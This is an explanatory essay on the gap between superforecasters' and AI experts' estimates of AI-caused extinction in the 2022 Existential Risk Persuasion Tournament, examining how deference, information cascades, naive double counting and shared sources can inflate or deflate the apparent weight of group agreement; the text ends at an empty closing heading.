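# Shared belief and deference behind estimates of AI extinction risk

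## What are the two groups, and what does the charge of shared belief say?

Estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will wipe out humanity range from a small fraction of one per cent to a third or more. People informally call such an estimate p(doom), though they often have different events and dates in mind. The high estimates tend to come from people who work on AI or its dangers. Superforecasters, whom forecasting tournaments have identified as among the most accurate people on short-range questions, tend to give low ones.

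One explanation for the gap is that the worried experts belong to a connected community that repeats the same arguments and figures, so a hundred of them may amount to far fewer than a hundred separate judgments. A critic can make the same charge against the superforecasters, who may share a habit of scepticism.

### The tournament and the people in it

The main comparison of the two groups comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, who spent four months making forecasts, writing out their reasons and arguing, mostly without changing one another's minds. At the end the median superforecaster put the probability of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction meant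 a world population below 5,000. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports these medians:

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 200 |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 37 |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
| Death of over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |

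The extinction figures come from 88 superforecasters but only 29 AI experts. Hadshar's introduction reverses the tournament's headcounts, giving 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Readers often confuse these medians with those for extinction from any cause, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives as 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. All the numbers predate ChatGPT.

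"Expert" is a loose word here. The organisers contacted existential-risk organisations, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose 80 based on their publications and work history: 32 in AI, 12 in biological risk, 12 in nuclear risk, 9 in climate, and 15 generalists who study long-run risks to humanity. Many had ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources and supplies many of AI safety's people and funders. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, said this was in many ways a convenience sample of people willing to take on a four-month project.

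How much the experts knew about AI is disputed. The organisers said they included well-published researchers from leading laboratories. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and is quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, but he met only a small fraction of the participants. Not every AI expert in the XPT was a concerned expert, meaning someone who works on AI or its risks and gives a high probability of extinction or of existential catastrophe (a broader term that also includes unrecoverable collapse). At least half of the AI experts gave 3% or less.

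The superforecasters, whose credentials are clearer, come from the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a forecasting programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Superforecasters were the top 2% of the project's forecasters, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* notes that most of them stayed in that top group. Across all the project's forecasters, performance in one year correlated at 0.65 with performance in the next, which is too high to be luck. But the questions were about things like foreign elections, the price of gold and the chance of protests, and the answers came soon enough for the forecasts to be scored. Superforecasters earned the label through their record on such questions, and they need not share a view about AI. McCluskey, for example, was among the more worried participants.

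Nobody can yet check which group is more accurate about extinction. Shortly before the tournament, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) described existential risk as a domain with slow feedback on accuracy. The extinction question resolves in 2100, and even then survival would barely separate the two forecasts. The superforecasters' median implies a 99.62% chance of survival and the experts' median implies 97%, so someone who began by giving the two medians an even chance of being the right probability would move only to about 50.7 against 49.3 in the superforecasters' favour. Extinction would favour the experts' median by eight to one, but at most a few thousand people would be alive to make the comparison.

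The available substitutes are weak. For the long-range questions, the organisers also asked participants to predict what other superforecasters and experts would answer, and rewarded those who came closest. This method, which they call reciprocal scoring, is useful for many purposes, but it cannot show whether a group has merely talked itself into agreement, because a person who knows the group's habits will score well either way. Short-range accuracy has not separated the camps so far. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions resolved out of 172 and beliefs about long-run risk.

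### Five ways a group can come to agree

Because there is no score to consult, people rely on who believes what and how many believe it. How informative this is depends on how those people came to agree.

Members of a group may agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Superforecasters and experts in the XPT gave virtually the same probability, about 0.004%, for extinction by 2100 from asteroids and other causes outside human control. Karger attributes this to historical data on such events, which give everyone a rate to start from. Agreement of this kind doesn't make a group's estimate less reliable. The match on these risks also shows that the experts were not simply more alarmed about everything. The two groups disagreed on questions without such data, where forecasters are freer to rely on habit and the views of people around them.

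Deference means moving one's estimate toward another person's because that person holds it. One expert in the tournament explained that the forecasts came from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), and a superforecaster objected that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence. The objection goes too far, since a careful author's opinion is some evidence. But if ten people take a figure from Ord, it is still only as good as Ord's reasoning, however confident they are.

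In an information cascade, people ignore their own evidence and copy earlier choices, so later choices add no information. For example, a researcher whose own reading points to a 1% risk might hear three colleagues say 10% and say 10% too. The next person to speak then hears the same estimate from four people. This is worse than ordinary deference to a well-informed person, because the group's members may together hold enough private evidence to correct a mistake but never share it.

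Community reinforcement makes people more confident through repeated exposure to the same arguments and the approval of peers, without their learning anything new. McCluskey gave himself as an example. He had spent so much time on LessWrong, a discussion forum where many people take AI risk seriously, that he "mostly forgot the existence of smart people" who thought recent progress in AI was hype, and he came to the tournament unprepared to answer them. Reinforcement distorts an estimate most directly, because it shifts the number itself without any evidence.

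The last possibility is selection, where the people who joined the field were those who already agreed. A student who finds the argument for AI extinction convincing takes a job in AI safety, and her flatmate, who doesn't, becomes a dentist. A later survey of the field reaches only the student, though both may have reasoned carefully and independently. If 1,000 people weigh the argument and the 50 who find it convincing make up the field, a poll of the field will show unanimous agreement with an argument that 95% of those who considered it rejected. Careful reasoning by the people polled can't correct this bias, because it comes from who is in the sample.

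Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that three superforecasters declined to take part in the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and did not expect to enjoy the questions. He also raised the possibility that the most worried experts stayed away because they had more urgent things to do. Both absences would have narrowed the gap between the medians, so the gap between the wider populations could be larger than the one the XPT measured. Karger was less troubled by the possible absence of worried experts, since the estimates of the experts who took part were close to those in earlier surveys.

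Whether the group's estimate is wrong is a separate question from whether the group's size is evidence for it. Sharing evidence does not make the estimate less sound, but it means that a tenth person who agrees adds almost no new evidence. Deference leaves the estimate as sound as its source. Cascades, reinforcement and selection can each leave a large and sincere group confident in an estimate that the evidence available to it does not support.

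### The two charges

The charge against the concerned experts is that their agreement reflects their community more than a set of findings. The field is small, and its members read the same books and forums, attend the same events and often depend on the same funders. Newcomers arrive through circles that already take the danger seriously, learn the argument along with a rough probability, and earn respect for taking both seriously. People who find the argument weak leave for other work and are no longer counted among the experts. No result due this decade will show that anyone's estimate for 2100 was too high. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a finding from the tournament that fits the charge, which is that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of that risk. People who mostly hear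 their own side would make that mistake, but so would people who merely assume that others think as they do, which is common even outside closed communities.

The same charge can be made against the superforecasters, and on its face it is equally strong. They are also a small group, picked by a single project that had trained its forecasters and put them in teams, as Popular Science recounts in *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*. They still keep a forum of their own. They earned their standing on questions where expecting little change is usually right, so people inclined to predict dramatic change were unlikely to reach the top 2%. If the coming century breaks with the past, their shared instinct to expect little change will be wrong, and no result due this decade will show that their estimates for 2100 were too low.

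In the tournament, superforecasters did better than experts at reciprocal scoring. Hadshar attributes this to their skill at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. She says this may be because superforecasters are a "relatively small social group" who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. McCluskey adds that many of them saw recent AI progress as the kind of hype that had disappointed before, and that he could not get them to look closely at why he disagreed. This is one frustrated participant's account, and a sceptic could make the same complaint about people on McCluskey's side.

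Both charges could be true. If so, the XPT compared two communities, and the number of people in either who hold a view would be a poor guide to the risk.

### What the history of a belief can show

Even if one of the charges is entirely correct, the group's number could still be right. Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is the genetic fallacy. Most people believe that the Earth goes round the Sun because a teacher told them, and hardly any have checked, but the belief is still true.

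How people came to hold a belief affects how much weight their number deserves. Suppose someone raised her estimate on hearing that 100 experts agreed, then learned that 90 of them took their figure from the other ten. She should undo whatever part of the increase came from the 90, but go no lower, since copying a claim is not evidence against it and the ten original judgments still stand. Even if all 100 would have believed the claim whether or not it was true, their agreement would just not be evidence either way. The arguments would be no better or worse than before, and she would have to assess them directly. The same reasoning applies to someone who lowered her estimate because the superforecasters were nearly unanimous.

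This sort of accounting requires knowing which kind of estimate each person gave. An independent impression is what a person would believe from the arguments alone, while an all-things-considered view also takes into account what others believe. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, published something close to both. He had put the chance of AI extinction at 33%, then lowered it to between 20% and 25% in response to a tournament whose figures he summed up as 0.3% to 5%. The lower range is his all-things-considered view. The 33% only approximates his independent impression, because he mentions trusting others with high estimates, including Ord.

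Both numbers are legitimate, but they have different uses. A person deciding what to do should normally act on the all-things-considered view, because it draws on more information. But that view is the wrong one to use when pooling opinions. Suppose Ann's independent impression is 20% and Bob's is 2%, which average 11%. If Bob respects Ann and moves halfway toward her, he reports 11%, and the average of the two reports rises to 15.5%. Ann's judgment now has three quarters of the weight and Bob's has one quarter, though the two seem to be weighted equally. Alexander saw this problem and suggested that people might act on the adjusted figure but keep their original estimate intact, so that others do not "double-update" on their opinion.

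The XPT's headline medians summarise all-things-considered views, collected after participants had spent four months reading one another's forecasts and reasons. Its organisers also collected a first round of private forecasts before participants saw one another's views. These are closer to independent impressions, but an expert who had read Ord in 2020 would already have known his estimate when forecasting in June 2022.

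## How does an information cascade start, and can one form among people who state probabilities?

Economists have studied information cascades since 1992, and their central result is that even careful people who want only to be right can fall into one. This can happen whenever people see what others chose but not the evidence behind the choice. Some responses to AI risk, such as signing an open letter, fit that description well, but stating a probability of extinction does not.

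### The queue

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, imagined people in a queue who decide one after another whether to adopt something or reject it. Adopting is either good for everyone or bad for everyone, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each person receives a private piece of evidence, called a signal, which is correct with probability p, where p is greater than one half. People know the order of the queue and see every earlier decision, but not the signals behind those decisions. Agreeing with the others brings no benefit in itself. Someone whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin to decide.

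The first person has only her own signal, so she follows it. The second person can infer her signal from her choice. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and he tosses a coin.

If the first two people chose differently, their choices cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first. But suppose both adopted. The first must have had a favourable signal. The second either had one too or had an unfavourable one, tossed a coin and adopted. Together their choices are somewhat stronger evidence than one favourable signal, so the third person adopts even if her own signal is unfavourable. The fourth person knows this and learns nothing from her choice. He has only the first two choices to learn from, as she did, so he adopts whatever his own signal is, and so does everyone after him. Likewise, if the first two people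 reject, everyone after them rejects.

Abhijit Banerjee, who independently published a similar model in the same year, used restaurants as his example. As Eyster and Rabin (2010) retell it in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, diners start out 51% sure that restaurant A is better than restaurant B, and each has a private signal about which is better. The first diner's signal favours A, so she goes to A. Even if the second diner's signal favours B, it only cancels out hers, and the initial 51% tips him towards A. The third diner realises that the second would have gone to A whatever his signal, so she ignores his choice, makes the same calculation he did and also goes to A. If 99 of 100 diners have signals favouring B but the one whose signal favours A arrives first, all 100 eat at A.

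### How often the group ends up wrong

Suppose that signals are right 60% of the time and that adopting is in fact good. The first two people both adopt with probability 0.6 × (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.48, where the 0.2 is the chance that the second person gets an unfavourable signal and the coin then comes up for adopting. They both reject with probability 0.4 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.28. In the remaining 24% of cases they disagree, and the third and fourth people start again with the same odds. A wrong cascade therefore has a probability of 0.28/0.76, or about 37%. For any p the formula is

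(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

The chance that ten people in the queue choose without starting a cascade is below 0.1%, and on average fewer than three people make a choice from which the others can learn anything.

The third person is still right to copy. Two adoptions raise the probability that adopting is good from 50% to about 63%. Her own unfavourable signal lowers it to 53%, which still favours adopting. The thousandth person, who has watched 999 people adopt, also starts from 63%, because the last 997 choices carried no information.

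People who ignored one another would each be wrong 40% of the time, so a cascade, at 37%, is only slightly better. If 100 people instead wrote down their signals independently and took a majority vote, the vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time. With signals that are 75% accurate, a wrong cascade still happens 19% of the time, while the majority vote would be wrong less than once in a million tries.

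The figures depend slightly on what people do when the evidence is evenly balanced. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a survey of thirty years of this research, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) assume that people then follow their own signal. Under that rule, the chance of a wrong cascade at 60% accuracy falls to 31%. The chance order of the signals affects the outcome under either rule. With the survey's rule, two favourable signals followed by two unfavourable ones lead everyone to adopt, and the same four signals in reverse order lead everyone to reject.

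It also matters who goes first. If the first person's signal is slightly more accurate than everyone else's, the second person copies her, and everyone's choice ends up depending on her signal alone. If hers is slightly less accurate, the second person uses his own. So everyone from the third person on is better off when the first person is slightly less well informed than they are. A group is most exposed to this problem when its most respected member speaks first.

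### Why cascades break easily

A cascade never contains much evidence, however many people have joined it, so a little public evidence can end it. Suppose 1,000 people in a queue have adopted, each with a private signal that is right 60% of the time. A study then comes out against adopting, and everyone knows that such studies are right only 54% of the time, so it is weaker evidence than any one person's signal. The next person with an unfavourable signal will now reject, because the study and that signal together outweigh the evidence in the cascade, and people's choices carry information again.

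In the 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public signals help. With signals that are right 75% of the time, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one public signal per thousand people raises this to 86%, and ten raise it to 98%. As a possible real example, they describe a New Mexico village where 84 growers could plant a hybrid maize that yielded three times as much as the old kind. None grew it in 1945 and 60% did in 1947, but by 1949 the share had fallen to 3% because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. The example is imperfect because people who have eaten the maize no longer need to guess from their neighbours' choices.

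Unlike a rational cascade, conformity becomes harder to break with each new member when a group punishes dissent or when people gain by making the same choice as others. A view that survives a good deal of contrary public evidence is therefore unlikely to be a rational cascade, though it could still be an error that people picked up from one another. Bohren (2014), in *Informational Herding with Model Misspecification*, shows that when people misunderstand how others process information, bad choices can persist despite public evidence against them.

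### Why a stated probability reveals more than a choice

A cascade can start because the choice to adopt or reject doesn't show how sure a person is. Someone who is 53% sure and someone who is 99% sure both adopt, and the people who choose after them can't tell the difference.

People in the queue could instead announce an exact probability that adopting is good. With 60% signals again, and the first two favourable, the first person says 60% and the second says 69%. A third person with an unfavourable signal says 60%. When she could only adopt or reject, she adopted and nobody learned her signal. Now the drop from 69% to 60% reveals it, and the fourth person can use it. Each announcement reflects all the evidence so far, so a careful listener needs only the latest one. After 100 people, 60 of them with favourable signals, the announced probability would be above 99.9%. In Ho Lee proved more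 generally in 1993 that rational people who reveal their beliefs this finely end up with the truth.

The same holds for the researcher whose own reading points to a 1% risk and who hears three colleagues say 10%. If she reports what she then believes, she will give a number below 10%, and the next person can roughly infer her reading from the difference. She hides it only if she says exactly 10%.

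She might do that for several reasons, which are also the exceptions to Lee's result. She might round her answer to the nearest 10%, for example, so that evidence that doubles her estimate from 2% to 4% doesn't change what she reports. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues describes a related problem at the ends of a scale. If nobody can report more than 75%, everyone whose belief is well above that reports 75%, and a cascade can form there. A questionnaire whose lowest answer is "under 1%" would create the same problem among sceptics, since people at 0.9% and 0.001% would tick the same box.

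Whether a cascade forms also depends on how people are rewarded. In Banerjee's model, people could choose any point on a continuous scale and still fell into wrong cascades, because they earned something only by hitting the right point exactly. A forecaster scored on how close she comes has reason to adjust a colleague's estimate to reflect her own evidence, but she may repeat it unchanged if she expects approval for quoting a respected estimate.

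Even when people can only adopt or reject, a wrong cascade won't last if someone occasionally receives evidence strong enough to outweigh the choices made before her. The others see her choose differently and infer that she had a good reason. Nobody in the queue of 60% signals ever receives evidence that strong.

### When listeners count the same evidence again and again

Lee's result depends on listeners who understand that each report already takes the earlier ones into account. Eyster and Rabin studied naive listeners, who treat each report as if it were based only on the speaker's private evidence.

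Suppose six people state, in turn, the probability that the answer to a question is yes. They start from even odds, and evidence can come in any strength. The first two each have evidence that would justify 60% by itself, and the other four each have evidence that would justify 40%. A careful listener starts from the latest report and adjusts it for her own evidence. A naive listener combines all the earlier reports with her own evidence, as if the reports were independent.

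| Person | Own evidence alone | Careful report | Naive report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 69% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 84% |
| 5 | 40% | 40% | 96% |
| 6 | 40% | 31% | 99.8% |

In odds, a report of 60% is 1.5 to 1 and a report of 69% is 2.25 to 1. The third person multiplies these together and then divides by 1.5 for her own contrary evidence, which leaves 2.25 to 1, or 69%. She has counted the first person's evidence twice, because the second person's report already included it. The fourth person counts it four times, and the tenth counts it 256 times, which makes it half the total weight. After six people, the sixth is almost certain of yes, even though four of the six had evidence for no.

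This is a worse failure than a cascade, because the group becomes confident. Eyster and Rabin show that someone who starts from even odds and reasons correctly can be 99% sure of a falsehood at most about 1% of the time, however she got her information. Careful people can herd often or confidently, but they can't often be confident and wrong, as naive people can. In simulations with signals of widely varying strength, the tenth naive person was at least 95% sure of the wrong answer 11% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the tenth careful person and about 0.3% for a person who listened to nobody. The tenth naive person was over 95% sure of the right answer 89% of the time, but naive groups relied so heavily on their first few members that misleading early signals were very hard to overcome.

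New evidence doesn't reliably correct such a group. Eyster and Rabin also modeled three people who take turns forever, each receiving a new private signal at every turn. Any of them could learn the truth by ignoring the other two, but there is some chance that all three settle permanently on the wrong answer. The model resembles, in exaggerated form, an online forum where the same people restate their estimates year after year.

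People are probably not as naive as this. Eyster and Rabin call complete neglect an unrealistic simplification and expect some of its predictions to be wrong. But full discounting is also hard to believe. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) point out that imitation makes a crowd's behaviour massively redundant as evidence, and they doubt that people who see all their neighbours choose the same restaurant fully allow for this. Doing so would be harder still with p(doom) because, unlike Lee's careful listener, someone who collects figures from podcasts and blog posts doesn't know the order in which people spoke or who had heard whom.

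### What people do in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested information cascades in a laboratory experiment in 1997. They used two urns, one with two light balls and one dark, the other with two dark and one light, and chose one at random. Taking turns, each subject heard the earlier guesses, privately drew a ball, put it back and publicly guessed which urn it came from. Subjects earned money for a correct guess. In most of the rounds where the early guesses made copying rational, later subjects copied them, even when their own ball pointed to the other urn.

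A run of identical guesses doesn't prove that anyone ignored their own evidence, because everyone may have drawn the same colour, or may have been willing to guess differently if they had drawn stronger evidence. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, therefore asked subjects for their beliefs as well as their choices. Outside a laboratory, people who note that a field is unanimous rarely have such a separate record of beliefs.

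With more data, people appeared to copy others too little. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, pooled 13 experiments of this type. To earn the most, a subject should have gone against her own signal whenever it was more likely wrong than right. The average subject did so only when the odds that it was wrong exceeded two to one. When following the others paid better, most choices were mistakes.

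*Do We Follow Others when We Should?* (Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel, 2012), a comment on that paper, found a smaller version of the same bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the accuracy of the signals from the draws that happened to occur. The comment used the true accuracy, which is the better method because the experimenters had set it and told the subjects what it was. It covered 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, a set that largely overlapped with Weizsäcker's. Subjects went against their own signal 60% of the time when that was the best choice, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and followed it 92% of the time when that was best. The tipping point was a 61% chance that the signal was wrong, down from 68%. The mistakes also cost subjects fairly little. They earned 87% of what the best choice would have brought them when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have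 followed their own signal.

These results are evidence against the idea that people readily ignore what they know and follow the crowd. Sticking with one's own signal even helps the group, because it reveals that signal to everyone who comes after.

These experiments are weaker evidence against naive herding. Eyster and Rabin argue that such experiments focus on how people weigh their own evidence against everyone else's, but that the long-run harm comes from how people weigh others' evidence, giving far too much weight to whoever spoke first. A person can give her own evidence too much weight and still count the first speaker's several times.

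It is uncertain how far the urn experiments apply to AI risk. The subjects knew how accurate a simple draw was, whereas nobody knows how accurate their own reading of the case for AI extinction is. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1955 experiment in which people who were less sure of their own judgment were more open to influence from others. So people may well copy each other more on AI extinction than they did in the urn experiments.

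### Joining, signing and forecasting

Research on cascades deals with things like crops, restaurants and investments, so applying it to AI risk requires checking whether its assumptions match what people in that field do.

Taking a job in AI safety reveals little about how high a person thinks the risk is. She may take it because she puts the risk at 2% or because she puts it at 60%, and her friends see only the job. If each newcomer treats the earlier arrivals as evidence, a cascade could fill a field based on what a few early members knew. But people in this field also publish their reasons at great length, so a newcomer can examine the arguments as well as see how many people have joined. People in the queue would eventually reach the right answer if they could see one another's signals and those signals were independent. Independence matters a great deal in AI safety because many people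 in the field learned the case from the same few books and essays.

The problem is also worse than in the queue, where everyone sees the rejections as well as the adoptions, because selection hides the people who looked into AI safety and rejected it. A careful newcomer would allow for these people, but she would have to guess how many there were.

Signing an open letter is a coarser signal still, because it takes so little effort. A signature shows that the signer's worry passed the threshold set by the letter's wording, and people who put the risk at 2% and at 50% may both pass it. Those who sign after publication can see the earlier names, which are likely to be the most eminent because organisers like to start with them. With that order, later signatures reveal the least about the signers' own judgment. If organisers collect the first batch in private, those signatures may be separate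 judgments, so long as nobody used one famous name to win over the next. People also sign for reasons unrelated to evidence, since signing feels safer in company and a long list has more effect than a short one. A letter with 1,000 names could therefore contain little more information than its first few dozen.

A stated p(doom) is different because it can reveal the speaker's own evidence, as when someone says 5% after hearing 20%. The rational cascade is therefore a poor model of how such figures spread, and plain deference and naive herding fit better. If ten people at a workshop give their numbers in turn, a listener who treats them as ten independent impressions makes the mistake Eyster and Rabin describe, because most of the ten will have given all-things-considered views. The same mistake can make a forecaster who hears five others give figures below 1% far too sure that the risk is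 negligible.

The XPT recorded forecasts as probabilities, along with the reasons for them, which left far less room for a strict cascade than a show of hands would have. Double counting was still possible, because participants read forecasts that others had already adjusted. Sceptics make their coarse choices earlier, when they decide whether to spend any time on the subject. A forecaster who hears three respected colleagues call AI progress hype can't tell whether they would put the risk at 2% or at 0.01%, and may well decide not to look into it herself.

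The public has learned a great deal about AI since 2022. If either camp's belief had rested on a rational cascade, much less news should have been enough to make people rely on their own judgment again. They might then have reached the same view, particularly since the camps disagree about what progress in AI implies for extinction. But a belief that has lasted through those years probably rests on something other than a rational cascade, whether good evidence, naive double counting or conformity.

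## How much does agreement count when people share their sources?

Two people can make the same mistake without either copying the other. If both learned about AI risk from the same book and it is wrong, both will be wrong, even if each thought the matter through alone. Their agreement counts for less the more their errors overlap.

### Why fifty experts may count as three

In a simple model, n equally accurate experts estimate the same quantity, and each expert's error has two parts, one shared by the whole group and one of the expert's own. The typical size of an error is measured by its variance, the average of its square. The correlation between the experts' errors, r, is the fraction of the variance that comes from the shared part. If r is 0, the experts' errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they all make the same error.

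Averaging the estimates shrinks the experts' own errors, because some are too high and others too low, but it does nothing about the shared error. If a single expert's error has a variance of 1, the average has a variance of r + (1 − r)/n. An average of m experts with no shared error would have a variance of 1/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent opinions:

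n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The result goes back to Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). A later note, *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (1991), calls it surprising in its subtitle. With 50 experts and an r of 0.3, the effective number is about 3.2. Adding more experts can't raise it above 1/r, or about 3.3.

| Correlation r | 10 people | 50 people | 1,000 people | Upper limit |
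|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

When r is 0.3, a 51st expert from the same group adds about 0.003 of an independent opinion. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's adds one full opinion, more than any number of additional insiders could. A simple average of the 51 estimates would give the outsider 1/51 of the weight, but the most accurate combination would give the outsider nearly a quarter.

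Nobody knows r for concerned experts or for superforecasters, because measuring their errors would require knowing the truth about 2100. The spread of opinion within a group doesn't reveal r either, because it reflects only the errors that members don't share. Members may agree closely because each of them is accurate or because they all adopted the same mistake. Researchers could calculate r from questions that have already resolved, but a figure for elections or gold prices may not hold for extinction.

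The XPT's extinction medians come from 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. If the correlation r is 0.3 in both groups, the superforecasters count as 3.2 independent opinions and the experts as 3.1, so having more superforecasters adds almost nothing. If r is 0.5 among the superforecasters and 0.2 among the experts, the effective numbers are 2.0 and 4.4. Swapping the correlations gives 4.8 and 1.9. Someone could therefore make either group look like the better source by choosing values of r to suit their argument.

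A reader who has the shared source can sometimes do better than the upper limit. Suppose each expert gives half the weight to a famous report and half to separate, equally accurate evidence. Then r is 0.5, and an average of the experts' estimates can never be worth more than two independent estimates. But the reader can subtract the report's contribution from each estimate and recover what each expert knew separately. Fifty experts would then give her fifty separate pieces of evidence. To do this, she needs to know how much weight each expert gave the report, so the experts would have to tell her what they would believe if they had never read it.

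### One report counted three times

Shared sources can also mislead a reader who takes each new person's agreement as fresh evidence. Suppose she starts out putting the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, or odds of 1 to 99. She then reads a report that she judges should multiply those odds by 11, which brings them to 11 to 99, or 10%.

A friend then tells her that he believes the report's conclusion. She treats his belief as new evidence of the same strength, multiplies her odds by 11 again and reaches 55%. A second friend says the same, and she reaches 93%. If the friends read the same report and know nothing else about the subject, she should have stayed at 10%.

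Few people would give a friend's opinion as much weight as a long report, but smaller updates also add up. A reader who starts at 10% and multiplies the odds by only 1.3 for each of ten acquaintances who have read the report ends up at about 60%. The same arithmetic applies to evidence that lowers the estimate. If a reader starts at 10% and an essay on AI hype persuades her to divide the odds by 11, she should go down to 1%. If she then divides by 11 again for each of two friends who agree after reading the same essay, she ends up at about 0.008%, which is more than a hundred times too low.

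In the naive herding that Eyster and Rabin describe, people overcount earlier opinions because each new speaker's opinion already includes them. Here the two friends may never have spoken to each other, and both may have weighed the report correctly. Only the reader has made a mistake, and she can't discover it by asking whether her friends copied anyone.

She would also be wrong to ignore her friends if they have evidence that isn't in the report. If each friend has separate evidence that would multiply the odds by 1.5, she should multiply her starting odds of 1 to 9 (10%) by 1.5 twice, which gives 1 to 4 (20%). When a friend agrees with the report, she needs to know what part of his opinion doesn't come from it.

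### Does a follower's agreement ever count?

Philosophers have argued about whether a person who takes a belief from someone else adds any evidence for it. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a layperson should choose between experts who disagree, and whether she should side with the larger group. He imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion gets no more evidence from the followers' opinions, even though each follower is as reliable as the guru.

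Goldman's argument uses the same multiplication of odds as the example of the report. After the listener has allowed for the guru's belief, she should multiply her odds by this ratio when she hears that a follower agrees:

(chance that the follower agrees if the guru is right) / (chance that the follower agrees if the guru is wrong).

A blind follower agrees whether the guru is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the agreement doesn't change the odds that the guru is right. The same is true of a follower who agrees 80% of the time in either case. If a follower agrees 80% of the time when the guru is right and 40% of the time when he is wrong, agreement doubles the odds.

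Goldman accepted that a person can depend on a source and still add evidence. His example was someone who hears an expert's reasons, thinks of objections the expert never considered and finds that they fail. But he didn't think listeners should take this independence for granted. The philosopher John Pollock had suggested to him that experts' opinions could count as separate unless there was evidence to the contrary. Goldman replied that people who work in the same field are very often influenced by the same third expert, even if they don't influence each other.

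Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, defended, with qualifications, treating the number of people who hold a view as evidence for it, and rejected Goldman's claim that wholly dependent opinions add nothing. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reply with the example of a weather forecaster. People who repeat her forecasts without checking them may be good at judging forecasters even if they are bad at predicting the weather themselves. Their trust is then evidence that she is reliable, which makes her forecast more believable.

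Suppose half of all forecasters are right 90% of the time, the other half are right 50% of the time, and rain and no rain are equally likely. A listener who can't tell which kind of forecaster she is hearing should give a forecast of rain a 70% chance of being right. If she learns that someone who follows only the good forecasters expects rain because of this forecast, she should raise that to 90%. The follower knows nothing about the weather, but he would have been less likely to agree with a forecaster who was wrong. His agreement therefore passes Goldman's test, as long as the listener doesn't already know how good the forecaster is, so Coady and Goldman disagree less than it first appears.

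In 2013, Jennifer Lackey proposed autonomy as the test instead. She counts a dependent believer as autonomous if he assesses how reliable his source is, compares the belief with what he already knows and watches for evidence against it. Such a person's agreement adds support, she argues, even if his belief rests completely on the other person's word. A follower who does none of this is like a small child repeating what its parents say, and Lackey doesn't consider him the expert's equal.

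Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, agrees that checking can matter, but he asks whether an observer could have predicted the agreement. He imagines a student, Chad, who copies an exam answer from his classmate Beth. If Chad double-checks copied answers but never changes them, his agreement is worth no more than if he had copied blindly. If he has a 50% chance of catching a mistake, his agreement adds some evidence. Suppose Beth answers yes-or-no questions correctly five times out of six, so her answer alone is 83% likely to be right. If Chad agrees after such a check, the answer is 91% likely to be right. If he were as accurate as Beth and had reached the same answer independently, it would be 96% likely.

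Barnett also shows that opinions can be dependent even when nobody has influenced anybody. He describes two methods of telling a chicken's sex by sight, each right 90% of the time and impossible to misapply. Millions of people use one method and conclude that a chicken is male, while one person uses the other and concludes that it is female. An onlooker should consider both answers equally likely, because everyone using the same method was bound to reach the same answer.

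This applies to both sides of the argument about AI. If superforecasters are trained to start with how often similar things have happened, a hundred who do so may provide little more evidence than one. The same is true of a hundred concerned experts who all reason from the premise that a system more capable than humans would be hard to control. People do make mistakes in applying a method, so a second person's agreement helps rule those out, but it doesn't help show that the method suits the question.

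### A researcher who found no error

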